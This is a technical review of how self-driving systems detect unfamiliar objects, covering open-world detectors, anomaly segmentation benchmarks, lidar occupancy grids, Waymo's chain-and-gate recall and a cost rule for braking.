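In 2021, K. J. Joseph and colleagues defined *open-world object detection* and built an early detector for it, called ORE. Under their definition, a detector must classify known objects, find other objects and mark them as "unknown", and learn some of these as new classes once people have labelled them.

Most later detectors estimate whether a box contains an object at all, known as the box's *objectness*, separately from the object's class. Objectness is more likely than a class label to carry over to new things, since a mattress stands out from the road much as a car does. OrthogonalDet, a detector from 2024, computes objectness from the length of a box's feature vector and the class from the vector's direction, so that neither depends on the other.

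A detector still needs a way to learn what counts as an object. ORE took the boxes that matched no label but looked most like objects, and trained on them as if a person had labelled them unknown. Heo, Park and Park (2026) point out in *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* that these *pseudo-labels* often mark parts of known objects or real background, so the detector learns from its own errors.

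Researchers grade these detectors with four main measures:

- **Unknown recall** is the share of labelled unknown objects that the detector finds and calls unknown. A box usually counts if its intersection over union with the object is at least 0.5.
- **Mean average precision** (mAP) on the known classes shows whether the search for unknown objects has damaged ordinary detection.
- **Absolute open-set error** is the number of times the detector gives an unknown object a known label.
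- **Wilderness impact** divides the false detections that unknown objects cause by the number of known-class detections, usually at a fixed level of recall.

None of these metrics penalises a box that contains no object if the detector labels it "unknown". Precision would, but only some of the unknown objects in the test images are labelled. In *NEST*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) show their detector finding a slice of kiwi and a cake server that nobody had labelled, and precision would count both as errors. They also point out that recall can easily mislead. A detector that covered the image with a dense grid of boxes, all labelled "unknown", would find almost every unknown object.

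The usual test, M-OWODB, introduces the 80 classes of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, in four stages. In the first stage, the detector is trained to recognize 20 classes, including people, cars and dogs. The other 60, such as trucks, traffic lights and stop signs, are unknown. ORE found 4.9% of the unknown objects at this stage.

### A region for the unknown

The detector that Heo and colleagues built, DEUS, starts from a weakness of the energy score. Energy measures how badly an input fits the known classes, but both a mattress and an empty patch of road fit them badly. DEUS therefore gives unknown objects a region of their own in the space of features:

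1. It fixes 128 reference vectors, with the same angle between every pair, and assigns 64 to known objects and 64 to unknown ones.
2. For a box with features f, it computes one energy from each half: E_K(f) = −log Σ exp(w_i · f) over the known vectors w_i, and E_U(f) in the same way over the unknown ones.
3. It takes the difference Δ(f) = E_K(f) − E_U(f), which is positive when the box fits the unknown half better.
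4. Training pushes Δ below −m for labelled known objects and above m for pseudo-labelled unknown ones, where m is a chosen margin. It steers background towards the boundary between the halves.
5. In use, Δ raises or lowers the detector's ordinary score for "unknown", after rescaling to suit the image.

On the first three stages of M-OWODB, DEUS found 65.1%, 66.2% and 69.0% of the unknown objects. At the first stage, a version without the two halves but with the same improved pseudo-labels found 36.8%, and its mAP on known classes was almost identical to that of DEUS. On aerial photographs, DEUS found 58.1% of the unknown objects at the first stage, compared with 23.7% for OrthogonalDet, but less than 30% at later stages.

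Some of this gain may come from classifying more boxes as unknown, which Heo and colleagues give as the reason for a slight loss on known classes. Their figures are also hard to compare with those of other researchers because they corrected duplicated labels in M-OWODB. After the correction, they measured 36.3% for OrthogonalDet at the first stage, compared with the published figure of 24.6%.

### Reading objectness from an ordinary detector

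DEUS has to be trained as a detector in its own right, which takes time. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, asked whether a detector that somebody has already trained on many classes contains a usable signal of objectness. Their system, NAN-SPOT, leaves a standard detector unchanged and reads the hidden values z from which it computes its answer. From these it calculates the *negative-aware norm* (NAN):

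NAN(z) = (sum of the absolute values in z) / (number of values above zero)

The score is 6/2 = 3 for z = (4, 0, 2, 0) and 6/4 = 1.5 for z = (1, 2, 1, 2). For the same total, a response concentrated in fewer values scores higher.

On its own, NAN separates unknown objects from background better than the detector's confidence. But it gives high scores to tiny fragments and to boxes along the edge of the image. NAN-SPOT therefore combines five numbers: NAN, the confidence, the size of the box, and the distances from the centre and the edge of the box to the edge of the image. A random forest, which averages the outputs of 100 small decision trees, turns the five numbers into one objectness score. The system keeps the 100 boxes with the highest objectness and assigns a known class to those with a detector confidence above 0.25. It labels the rest as background if their objectness is low and as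 unknown otherwise.

For the test, the researchers relabelled an existing image collection by hand. The result, COCO-Open, has 890 images with 1,853 labelled unknown objects, up from 433 in the original. NAN-SPOT found 39.2% of them, averaged over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. Two earlier detectors, PROB and HYP-OW, found 37.6% and 37.5%. The detectors differed more in how often they gave unknown objects a known label. NAN-SPOT did this 308 times, compared with 881 for HYP-OW and 1,855 for PROB.

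NAN contributed little to this, since recall was still 37.4% without it. The random forest also had an advantage because it learned from about 400 images in which people had labelled unknown objects as well as known ones. It trained in about a minute, compared with 140 hours or more for the others, but that minute doesn't include training the underlying detector. Zhang and colleagues show NAN-SPOT marking road barriers in driving scenes but did not measure its accuracy there.

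### Where the unknown objects get lost

The NEST study traces what happens to each of the 15,704 unknown objects at the first stage of M-OWODB. When the detector had only known classes, it placed a box on 67.3% of these objects and gave every boxed object a known label, with two-thirds of the trucks labeled as cars.

Adding a "not known" output cut these wrong labels to 0.4% of the objects, but the detector still reported only 0.52% of the unknown objects. It keeps only 100 boxes per image, and empty background filled them because it received a higher "not known" probability (a median of 0.84) than the unknown objects did (0.69). Unknown objects scored lower because they can look somewhat like known ones, as a truck looks like a car. As a result, the final selection dropped 61.1% of the unknown objects even though each had a good box with the right label.

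Reversing the order to put boxes with a *lower* "not known" probability first raised recall to 37.6%. NEST raised it further, to 43.5%, by using a *ranker*, which predicts how tightly a box fits whatever it contains. The ranker learns from known objects by predicting each box's overlap (intersection over union) with the nearest label. Training leaves out boxes with an overlap of 0.3 or less, because a perfect box around an unlabelled mattress has zero overlap with any label, and the ranker would otherwise learn to give it a low score.

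NEST's advantage over earlier detectors depends on how many boxes each detector labels as unknown. In a version of the test that introduces the COCO classes in random order, NEST found 42.5% of unknown objects at the first stage and OrthogonalDet found 14.4%. When Zhang and colleagues limited NEST to the same number of unknown boxes as OrthogonalDet, about 12 per image, it found 20.7%. NEST still did better, but its relative improvement was less than half as large. Zhang and colleagues left DEUS out of this comparison because its selection method appears to keep a varying number of boxes, so its 65.1% does not show that it is better than NEST. The same caution applies to the 52.1% that Ye and colleagues report for OW-DAR on another version of the test.

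NEST also tries to assign each unknown object to a broader group, such as "animal" for a zebra. It models each known class as a bell-shaped distribution of feature values, combines the distributions for dogs and giraffes into a region for animals, and widens that region to allow for animals it has not seen. It learns how much to widen the region through training in which one class at a time is hidden and it must predict the group instead. At the third stage of the random-order test, NEST chose the right group for 49.5% of the unknown objects it had found. It found and correctly grouped 26.7% of all unknown objects at that stage.

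Knowing which group an object belongs to is often enough to choose a response, as in Bing Liu's example of a car treating something doglike as a dog. But at this accuracy, a car would mistake many animals for furniture or furniture for animals, so the predicted group can justify more caution but not less.

### Searching by name

An *open-vocabulary detector* uses a vision-language model to look for objects from a list of names that users can extend by typing new ones. It turns each name and each image region into a vector in a shared space, and labels a region with the closest name if the match is good enough. The detector still depends on someone thinking of the right names, and nobody can list every object that might appear on a road, such as everything that might fall off a truck.

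Li, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Open Vocabulary to Open World*, show that a missing name has the same effect as a missing class. The detector gives lookalikes the wrong label and draws no box around other objects. As a remedy, they tried adding the word "object" to the names given to YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector, and tested it on real driving scenes from the nuScenes collection. At the first stage, only types of vehicle were known, so pedestrians and other traffic participants counted as unknown. YOLO-World found 2.1% of the unknown objects and gave known names to unknown objects 12,316 times.

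The word "object" fits a car as well as it fits a mattress, so it does little to direct the search towards unknown things. The researchers therefore subtracted what the known classes have in common:

w_U = w_0 − α · w̄ / ‖w̄‖

Here w_0 is the vector for "object", w̄ is the average of the known classes' vectors and α sets how much to subtract. The detector then searches for w_U as it would for a class name. To catch unknown objects that look like known ones, a small network for each known class is trained to map examples of that class close to a fixed point. If the detector calls a box "truck" but its features lie far from every class's point, the label changes to "unknown". The subtraction alone raised recall to 24.5%, the lookalike check alone to 28.8%, and both together to 45.5%, with 1,724 wrong names.

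Ordinary open-world detectors did even worse than YOLO-World on these streets. OrthogonalDet, which had found 24.6% of unknown objects in M-OWODB, found 1.4%, and PROB found 0.5%. At the second stage, one version of OrthogonalDet found 0.0% but had the lowest open-set error, 28, because it reported so few objects. Results on everyday photographs are therefore poor predictors of performance on a road.

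The 45.5% may also overstate how well the model finds unknown objects, because pedestrians were left out of the list of names but appeared in the captioned images used to train the model.

### Marking pixels instead of boxes

A bounding box describes spilled gravel poorly, and planning a path requires knowing which part of the road is blocked. *Anomaly segmentation* scores how unfamiliar each pixel is, which produces a map of suspicious areas. The underlying network usually learns from Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes with 19 classes.

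Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, describe the three benchmarks that most of this work uses:

- **Fishyscapes** has 100 public images from Lost and Found, a collection of small obstacles on real roads, and 30 public images with objects pasted onto Cityscapes scenes.
- **SegmentMeIfYouCan** has an anomaly track with 100 test images of varied unusual objects, and an obstacle track with 327 test images of small hazards, some at night or in bad weather. The organisers keep the answers secret.
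- **RoadAnomaly** has 60 images of things such as animals, rocks and debris.

Yan and Elger's own method needs no extra training. It takes the area that a standard network labels as road, fills in the outline and looks for holes. CLIP, the image-and-text model, then compares each hole with descriptions of the 19 known classes. If CLIP's confidence in a match is above 80%, the method treats the hole as an ordinary object, such as a car or pedestrian, and lowers its score. This removes many false alarms, but it would also tend to miss a traffic light that had fallen onto the road, because traffic lights are familiar objects.

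Scores on the anomaly track have risen steeply. PEBAL (2022) trained a network to abstain on pixels from pasted objects. It reached an average precision (AP) of 49.1%, and its FPR95, the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged, was 40.8%. RbA (2023) judged whole regions instead of separate pixels and flagged regions that fit none of the known classes. Its AP was 90.9%. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) reached an AP of 96.6% and an FPR95 of 2.5%.

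Most of that rise had happened by 2024, when UNO scored 96.3% with a slightly lower FPR95 than LARAD's. A difference of 0.3 points on 100 images is too small to mean much. LARAD's training method is more interesting than its score.

### Learning that something is in the wrong place

Developers commonly create training anomalies by cutting objects out of other photographs and pasting them onto street scenes. Mu and colleagues argue that this trains a network to detect odd texture. A pasted zebra differs from its surroundings in lighting and surface, so the network can detect it without learning where objects belong. It may miss a traffic cone or a rubbish bin in the driving lane, since both look normal in a street.

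They made their examples from objects that were already in the street scenes:

1. They collected background objects from Cityscapes that belong beside the road but not on it.
2. Software placed these at random positions on the road surface.
3. People removed images in which an object floated or had the wrong perspective.

This gave more than 6,000 images, called Logic-6K, in which the textures are familiar and only the position is wrong.

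A standard segmentation network, which stays fixed, labels the scene and produces a heatmap of 1 minus its highest class probability at each point. A small trainable branch then examines the patches where this value is above 0.1. It shares information between neighbouring patches to take account of an object's surroundings, then draws the final mask. Because the segmentation network never changes, the system labels known classes as accurately as it would without the branch. It processes about 14 images a second on a desktop graphics card, so a car at 65 mph would travel about two metres between images.

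On RoadAnomaly, the network scored an average precision of 89.4% after training on conventional pasted objects alone. Adding a set of more realistic road anomalies raised it to 92.1%, and adding Logic-6K raised it to 94.1%. Training on misplaced objects therefore helped, but foreign objects still accounted for most of the score.

This is also only indirect evidence that the network has learned about placement. RoadAnomaly mostly shows animals, rocks and debris, which look strange wherever they are, and Mu and colleagues did not compare Logic-6K with 6,000 extra images of foreign objects. A test on cones and bins, half in the lane and half on the pavement, would test this more directly.

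The design may also miss some anomalies. If the fixed network assigns a patch to a known class with more than 90% confidence, the trainable branch can't attend to that patch directly when detecting anomalies. A road sign lying flat in the lane might look familiar enough to go undetected. LARAD also raised false alarms for a carriage and for distant mountains, because nothing like them had appeared in its training scenes.

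### The ranking changes with the benchmark

No method is best in every test. The figures below come from the comparison by Mu and colleagues, which also includes PixOOD (2026), a pixel-by-pixel method. Each cell gives AP (higher is better) and then FPR95 (lower is better), both in percent.

| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 49.1 / 40.8 | 45.1 / 44.6 | not listed |
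| RbA | 90.9 / 11.6 | 85.4 / 6.9 | 70.8 / 6.3 |
| UNO | 96.3 / 2.0 | 88.5 / 7.4 | 74.8 / 2.7 |
| PixOOD | 68.9 / 54.3 | 96.4 / 4.3 | 93.6 / 0.5 |
| LARAD | 96.6 / 2.5 | 94.1 / 4.0 | 77.8 / 11.6 |

PixOOD does far better than LARAD on Lost and Found but far worse on the anomaly track. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weaker result on Lost and Found to its reliance on the surroundings, which makes it less sensitive to the very small, isolated obstacles common in that dataset. Someone choosing between the two on the anomaly track alone would pick LARAD, which does worse on small debris, a large part of what a car has to look out for.

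In an image of 1280 by 720 pixels, which has 921,600 in total, a false alarm rate of 2.5% of normal pixels could cover up to about 23,000 pixels, the area of a square 150 pixels wide. FPR95 is the same whether these false alarms are scattered specks, which software can filter out, or one solid patch in the lane, which the car may brake for.

Results can be much worse in harder scenes. In DriveOSS, even the best model barely detected the unknown objects, though that test uses a different measure and its models were not trained with pasted objects.

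### Counting objects and following them through video

Scores based on pixel counts give more weight to large objects. Suppose an image contains two unknown objects, an overturned trailer of 99,000 pixels and a brick of 1,000. A method that marks the whole trailer and misses the brick finds 99% of the anomalous pixels but only half of the objects.

In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) tested 11 existing methods and two of their own on four sets of road video, scoring both pixels and whole objects. The object score, F1, combines the share of obstacles found with the share of detections that are real. On a set called SOS, RbA had the best pixel result, with an area under the precision-recall curve (essentially AP) of 86.2%, but its object F1 was 7.5%. A much simpler method, which uses the largest raw logit, had an object F1 of 31.4% despite a lower pixel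 score of 74.4%.

Their largest set has 12,480 frames in 12 long sequences from China, with obstacles such as cones, poles and bins. Obstacles fill only about 0.02% of the pixels, far less than in a typical benchmark image. The best method on this set was their own CC-SAM2, an adaptation of a general video segmentation model from Meta. It had an AUROC of 98.8% and an FPR95 of 3.9%, but its precision-recall score was only 2.1% and its object F1 was 0.48%. Because obstacle pixels are so rare, only about 1 in 200 pixels flagged at the FPR95 threshold would belong to an obstacle. The same rarity makes most alarms for whole objects false.

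Video also shows whether a method keeps detecting an obstacle over time. Methods that treat each frame separately can mark an obstacle in one frame and miss it in the next. Rai and colleagues measured consistency by taking the pixels that an obstacle covers throughout a short clip and calculating the share that a method marks in every frame. A method could score well by marking everything, so they combined this score with the same measure for the background.

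On the long Chinese sequences, CC-SAM2 scored 8.3% for consistency and the next best method 1.9%. But on SOS, the simple raw-logit method scored 60.2% and CC-SAM2 43.3%, so processing video does not guarantee steadier results. Giving CC-SAM2 eight frames at a time instead of two cut its object F1 on SOS from 26.3% to 2.7%. The researchers suspect this is because the labelled frames are at least about a third of a second apart, so the first and last frames have little in common. Video at the camera's full frame rate might give better results.

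All the methods that Rai and colleagues show were trained on German streets, and they raised many false alarms on video from India, especially at night. The still-image benchmarks include little darkness, and night and bad weather are mentioned only for the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. The video tests are easier than a real road in one respect, because the researchers removed obstacles under 100 or 225 pixels, depending on the set. Distant obstacles look small, and a fast car needs to detect them while they are still far away to have time to respond.

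None of these benchmarks includes a driving decision. They penalize a missed pixel on a plastic bag as much as one on a concrete block, and they score a detection that comes too late for the vehicle to stop the same as an early one. The maps also don't show what an object means. LARAD learns to flag roadside objects that turn up in the lane, so it would probably mark a fallen cone and a row of eight cones across a closed road the same way.

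## Finding obstacles by the space they occupy

The camera methods described so far detect a strange object by its appearance. A vehicle can also measure which parts of the space ahead are filled and avoid them, whatever fills them. A mattress that no detector recognises still reflects laser light, and the reflections show where it begins and how tall it is. This approach also covers things that are hard to define as separate objects, such as a bank of earth. *CoopOcc* (2026), a study of sharing sensor data between vehicles, points out that a list of detected objects describes only part of a scene.

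### Measuring distance

Lidar measures the position of each point that reflects a laser pulse by timing the pulse's return. The points thin out with distance and in bad weather, and a pulse that bounces off several surfaces can produce a false point, according to the paper on *TriO*, a system from the self-driving company Waabi (Sykora, Biswas and colleagues, 2026).

Radar uses longer waves, which pass through fog and rain, and it directly measures how fast something is approaching or receding. It also reaches further. When Sykora and colleagues predicted the space that vehicles fill more than 200 m ahead, removing the radar cut mean average precision from 42.6% to 34.5%, while removing the cameras cut it only to 42.2%.

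Stereo depth comes from two cameras a known distance B apart. An object appears shifted by d pixels between the two images, and its distance is

Z = f · B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 2,000 and B = 0.3 m, an object 20 m away shifts by 30 pixels and one 100 m away by only 6. If the software underestimates the shift by half a pixel, the distance comes out about 0.3 m too long at 20 m and 9 m too long at 100 m.

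### Adding up the evidence in a grid

A single reading can be wrong, so the software combines many of them. In 1985, Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes introduced the *occupancy grid*, which divides space into cells and stores for each one the probability that something fills it. Hornung, Wurm and colleagues (2013), in *OctoMap*, built an open-source version for robots that works in three dimensions. It stores each probability P as log-odds:

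L = log[P / (1 − P)]

If a cell starts at P = 0.5, its log-odds are 0, and each new reading is a simple addition:

L_new = L_old + L_reading

A reading that favours "occupied" with probability 0.7 adds log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Three independent readings of this kind bring the cell to 0.93.

| "Occupied" readings | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 0.84 |
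| 3 | 2.54 | 0.93 |

In OctoMap, Hornung and colleagues set the occupancy probability from a single laser beam at 0.7 for the cell where the beam ends and 0.4 for each cell it crosses on the way. A reading of 0.4 subtracts about 0.4 from the cell's log-odds of being occupied. Cells that no beam has reached stay "unknown". OctoMap keeps these separate from "free" cells because a robot can plan a safe path only through space it has measured.

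OctoMap also limits each cell's log-odds. Without a limit, a cell that 100 scans had shown to be free would have log-odds of about −40. If a box then fell there, it would take 48 "occupied" readings to bring the cell's probability of being occupied above 0.5, or almost five seconds at ten scans a second. OctoMap keeps the log-odds between −2 and 3.5 (probabilities of 0.12 and 0.97), so three readings are enough.

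According to University of Washington course slides, the simple addition assumes that the cells are independent of each other and that the robot's position is known. If the car's estimate of its position is off by 30 cm, the evidence goes into the wrong cells. The addition also assumes that the readings are independent, so it wrongly counts three scans of the same false reflection as separate evidence.

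### What falls between the beams

Lidar measures only where its beams point. For small angles, the gap between neighbouring beams is the distance multiplied by the angle in radians. With beams 0.1 degrees apart, the gap at 100 m is

100 m × 0.1 × π/180 = 0.17 m

When beams are 17 cm apart, a box 15 cm across can fit between them, and a box 30 cm across will reflect at most four pulses, in two rows of two.

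A chain across a driveway is harder still. If it is 2 cm thick and hangs almost level, it can lie between two rows of beams along its whole length. The gap shrinks to 2 cm only at about 11 m, a distance that a car at 25 mph covers in one second. (Real beams have some width, so one may clip the chain earlier, but the reflection will be weak.)

The grid can then erase what the lidar does catch. A beam that passes just above the chain and hits something behind it counts as evidence that the cells along its path are free. Hornung and colleagues had a related problem with beams that skimmed a floor and cleared cells that other beams had just marked as filled. They let a hit override any misses within the same scan, but misses in later scans still count. Since a hit adds 0.85 and a miss subtracts 0.4, a cell containing the chain drifts towards "free" if fewer than about a third of the scans that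 cross it register a hit.

### Waymo's recall over chains and gates

In May 2025, Waymo recalled the driving software in 1,212 robotaxis because some of them had collided with chains, gates and similar barriers. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025, recall 25E-034), the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had opened an investigation a year earlier. NHTSA cited seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo later told it about nine more between February and December 2024. None of the 16 collisions injured anyone.

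Waymo had already identified these barriers as a weakness and was updating its software when the investigation began. It released the final update on November 7, 2024, and had installed it across the fleet by December 26, so the recall required no further repairs. The company wrote that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. The filing contains no mileage, so readers can't use it to calculate a collision rate before or after the update.

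Waymo attributed the collisions to how its system either detected the object or responded to the detection. The separate field for the cause is marked "not reported". NHTSA (2025) described the defect in similarly general terms, as software that may cause a vehicle to hit certain barriers.

A system that never registered a chain needs better sensing, while one that registered it and drove on needs different rules for tracking or planning. Beam spacing could explain a missed chain, but it is less likely to explain a missed gate, which usually has much more surface to reflect a pulse. Software that discards small clusters of points as noise to prevent unnecessary braking could also discard a chain. Even a perfect occupancy grid is of little use if the planner doesn't act on a thin line of filled cells.

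### Predicting occupancy with a trained model

A grid built only from measurements has gaps wherever the sensors collected no data, such as behind a parked van. Newer systems therefore use a network trained to predict which cells are filled, including hidden ones, and often what fills them.

*Foundation4D* (2026), a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, predicts which space is filled using six cameras and no lidar. It divides space into cells 20 cm wide and covers up to 100 m ahead, so its test region contains 7.2 million cells. On OpenOccupancy, a standard benchmark, its predictions of filled space scored an intersection over union of 27.4%, compared with 25.5% for the best earlier camera system in the comparison. On NVIDIA's own test set, its scores fell sharply with distance.

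| Intersection over union (%) | 0–50 m ahead | 50–100 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All filled cells | 35.0 | 22.9 |
| Road | 56.1 | 35.8 |
| Car | 21.8 | 7.0 |
| Person | 8.3 | 0.8 |
| Pole | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| Traffic sign | 5.0 | 0.4 |

These figures understate how well the model works for collision avoidance. The test includes hidden cells, which the model has to guess. The measure also penalizes small shifts: if an object is two cells deep and the model places it one cell too far back, the score is only 33%, though that 20 cm error hardly matters for a car that stops well short. The class scores count a cell as an error if the model correctly marks it as filled but gives it the wrong label. But scores near zero for distant people and poles suggest that cameras alone don't locate thin or small objects reliably at that range.

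Training can also make a model depend on known classes again. On OpenOccupancy, *Foundation4D* fell furthest behind the best earlier system on barriers and traffic cones, possibly because its first round of training included no labels for either class. *OccAny* (2026) handles cities and camera arrangements that were not in its training data, but it still performs substantially worse than models trained with labels for the place where they are tested.

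The Waabi system avoids class labels altogether. Sykora and colleagues generate the training answers from the sensors:

1. The space between the lidar and the point where a pulse reflects must be empty.
2. A short stretch just behind that point counts as filled.
3. Software fits local ground planes to the lidar points and estimates from the camera images which way each surface faces. Anything that stands out from the ground counts as an obstacle.

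The network was trained on one driving dataset and tested on another, Spotting the Unexpected (STU), which has camera and lidar recordings of rare objects on roads. It separated obstacles from the road with an average precision of 81.6%. It reached 72.3% when its obstacle labels came from OWLv2, an image model that searches for objects by name.

Shape was more useful than object names for detecting whether anything was on the road. The geometric labels themselves covered 79.9% of the obstacle points in STU, while methods that search by name found at most 59.5%, even when the researchers looked through the scenes and supplied the names of the objects.

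Finding a filled cell is also easier than telling whether its contents are unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) added an unfamiliarity score to predicted occupancy and obtained an AUROC of only 65.5%.

### Harmless volume and hidden danger

A car that avoids all filled space will brake for things it could safely drive through. Steam from a manhole scatters laser pulses, and blowing leaves and plastic bags reflect them. Repeated readings don't help, because if a plume reflects light in every scan, the estimated probability that its space is occupied soon passes 0.93, as it would for a solid object.

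Sykora and colleagues separate filled space that blocks the path from filled space that doesn't, but their second category is for drivable surfaces such as slopes, so anything above the road counts as blocking. In one of their examples from STU, the method marks all three unexpected objects, two pigeons and a chair, as obstacles. Braking hard makes sense for the chair, but doing so for the pigeons could cause a rear-end collision.

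Comparing lidar with radar can help distinguish steam from solid objects. Radar passes through fog, so a dense cloud of lidar points with no radar echo may be steam. But cardboard also reflects radar weakly, so the points may be a cardboard box, and the missing echo alone is not enough reason to drive on.

Off-road vehicles constantly face this problem because they often have to drive through tall grass, which fills space. In *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 study, combining lidar with cameras predicted filled space more accurately on the ORAD-3D benchmark. But a camera-only model was better at marking where the vehicle could drive, scoring 70.3% against 65.9% and 62.4% for two models that combined several sensors. The camera-only model had a newer type of network, which may explain part of its lead, but appearance clearly carries information about what a vehicle can drive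 over.

Other dangers have little detectable volume. Standing water, for example, has a flat surface, and its depth can't be seen from above. Flooded roads led to a separate robotaxi recall.

Holes are hard to detect with lidar because they occupy no space and the beams meet the road at a very shallow angle. From a sensor 2 m above the road, rows of beams 0.1 degrees apart land about 2 m apart at a distance of 50 m and 9 m apart at 100 m, so an open manhole can easily fit between them. A robot that enters only cells it has measured as both free and supported by ground would stop at the edge, but a car on a fast road can't treat every unmeasured patch of tarmac as a hole.

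Cables are solid but at least as thin as chains. Lidar alone could not detect cables or nails close to the road surface, so Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAD*, searched the camera images first when they collected unusual objects for a benchmark.

### Adding camera evidence

OpenAD contains 2,000 scenes from five existing driving datasets, with 6,597 unusual objects and 13,164 common ones in 206 classes. The objects include open manhole covers, cement blocks, tangled wires and bicycles hanging from the backs of cars. A detector must locate each object in three dimensions and name it.

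Detectors with a fixed list of classes were credited with finding less than 0.1% of the objects whose classes were absent from their training data. This figure can understate how well they locate obstacles, because the test counts a detection only if its label closely matches the correct one. A detector that draws a box around a cement block but labels it a car gets no credit, though a vehicle using it would still avoid the block.

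Xia and colleagues built a detector that finds and names objects in camera images, then estimates their 3D position and size. With cameras alone, one version found 3.6% of objects from unseen classes in nuScenes, the dataset used for training, and 3.7% in the other four datasets. Adding lidar to correct the distances raised these figures to 11.2% and 17.0%, and the average position error fell from 1.34 m to 1.06 m.

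Combining this version with BEVFusion, a conventional camera-and-lidar detector, raised recall over all objects from 33.5% to 48.3%, but average precision rose only from 15.6% to 16.3%. According to Xia and colleagues, models that can label anything also tend to detect irrelevant things, such as the sky, or several parts of the same object.

A detector can look for objects in general, without needing to name them. *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025) describes one that also uses image data. Its recall of novel objects was 13.5% higher than that of a detector with fixed classes and 16% higher than that of one that searches for objects by name.

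Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *ReinSeg*, start from the lidar points and use the cameras to adjust how unfamiliar each point appears:

1. A lidar network called LIDO computes a list of feature values for every point.
2. The system groups the points into cells 25 cm wide, seen from above. Each filled cell then draws on whichever parts of eight camera images seem most relevant to it.
3. The image information adjusts the features of each point, but by no more than 10% of their overall size.
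4. LIDO's original scoring rule turns the adjusted features into an unfamiliarity score.

On STU, LIDO alone had an average precision of 27.5% and a false-positive rate of 34.9% at 95% recall (FPR95). ReinSeg had an average precision of 35.7% and an FPR95 of 10.6%, and it processed about 22 scans a second.

The cameras account for only part of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues also retrained the lidar network on ordinary scans from STU, at first together with the image-processing part. When the retrained network scored points without images, its FPR95 was already down to 12.9% and its average precision up to 30.0%. Training the add-on without images raised average precision to 33.0%, and including images raised it to 35.7%. Replacing those images with ones from another part of the same drive lowered it only to 35.0%, which suggests that even the gain from images depends little on what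 the cameras see at that moment.

The 10% limit had a much larger effect. Without it, average precision fell to 18.4% and FPR95 rose to 77.8%, because the image information overwhelmed the features that the scoring rule relied on. With the limit, the system did better than the lidar network alone even when all the cameras were blacked out, so a vehicle with mud on its lenses can still detect objects with its lidar.

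An FPR95 of 10.6% still means far more false alarms than correct detections, because only about one point in 2,200 in the test belongs to an unexpected object. At the threshold that catches 95% of these points, each scan has about 42 correctly flagged points and nearly 10,500 false ones, mostly on the road surface. Software would have to group the flagged points into objects and compare several scans before a planner could use them. The test also covers only the first 50 m, which a car at 65 mph travels in less than two seconds.

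ReinSeg can only score points that the lidar has measured. If a cable reflects no pulses, ReinSeg has no points to score, even if the cable is clearly visible in the camera image. The OpenAD detector starts with the image and could still find the cable, but it would have to estimate the distance from appearance alone.

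## Choosing whether to drive on, slow, steer around or stop

Suppose a car's sensors detect an object half a metre high in the lane ahead that its software can't classify. The car can drive on, slow down, steer around the object or stop. Driving on risks hitting it. Braking hard risks a rear-end collision if the driver behind is too close, and swerving risks hitting a vehicle in the next lane. If the car stops and stays there, it blocks traffic and may need help from a remote operator to get moving again.

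The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of Uber's self-driving test cars lists 37 crashes and minor incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, all while the cars were driving themselves. In 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, and in eight another vehicle sideswiped it. The test car hit something only twice. It struck a bent bollard that partly blocked its lane, and it hit a parked car after the person at the wheel took over and swerved away from an oncoming vehicle. The list doesn't show how many of the rear-end crashes followed needless braking, and drivers run into the back of ordinary cars too.

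### What a car can learn without a name

Motion is probably the most useful property, and the car can measure it from two positions and the time between them. If an object 7 m to the left of the car's path has moved 0.7 m towards it in the last half second, its sideways speed is 1.4 m/s and it will reach the path in five seconds. The car can make this first forecast without a label, but a label improves it, because a pedestrian may stop and wait while a rolling tyre won't.

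Height and width determine whether the car can pass over the object or beside it. A car with 15 cm of ground clearance can straddle a plank 5 cm thick but not a block 20 cm high. At 100 m, the rows of lidar beams in the earlier example are 17 cm apart, so the plank and the block may each reflect only one row. At 30 m, the rows are 5 cm apart and the lidar can distinguish the plank from the block, but a car at motorway speed no longer has room to stop.

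Hardness is more difficult to judge, since none of the usual sensors measures it from a distance. Something that flutters in the wind is probably light, and a strong radar echo suggests metal, but a closed carton looks much the same whether it is empty or full of floor tiles.

Other drivers supply evidence too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an object is dangerous, and that drivers steer around 90% of dangerous objects but only 30% of harmless ones. If the car ahead drives straight over it, Bayes' rule gives

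(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.70) = 1.6%

If the car ahead steers around it, the probability rises to 25%. These figures are invented, and other drivers' behaviour is limited evidence. A low saloon may still hit a block that a pickup truck cleared, and when five drivers swerve one after another, the last four may just be copying the first.

### Comparing the costs

If p is the probability that the object is dangerous to hit, the car should brake when

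p × (cost of hitting it) > (cost of braking)

If hitting a dangerous object has a loss of 100 and braking has a loss of 2, on a scale that combines injuries, damage and delay, the car should brake when the probability that the object is dangerous exceeds 2/100, or 2%. Driving on has an average loss of 1 at a probability of 1%, so braking isn't worth it, but at 5% the average loss rises to 5 and the car should brake. The rule assumes that braking prevents the collision and that the object doesn't convey an instruction, as a row of cones does.

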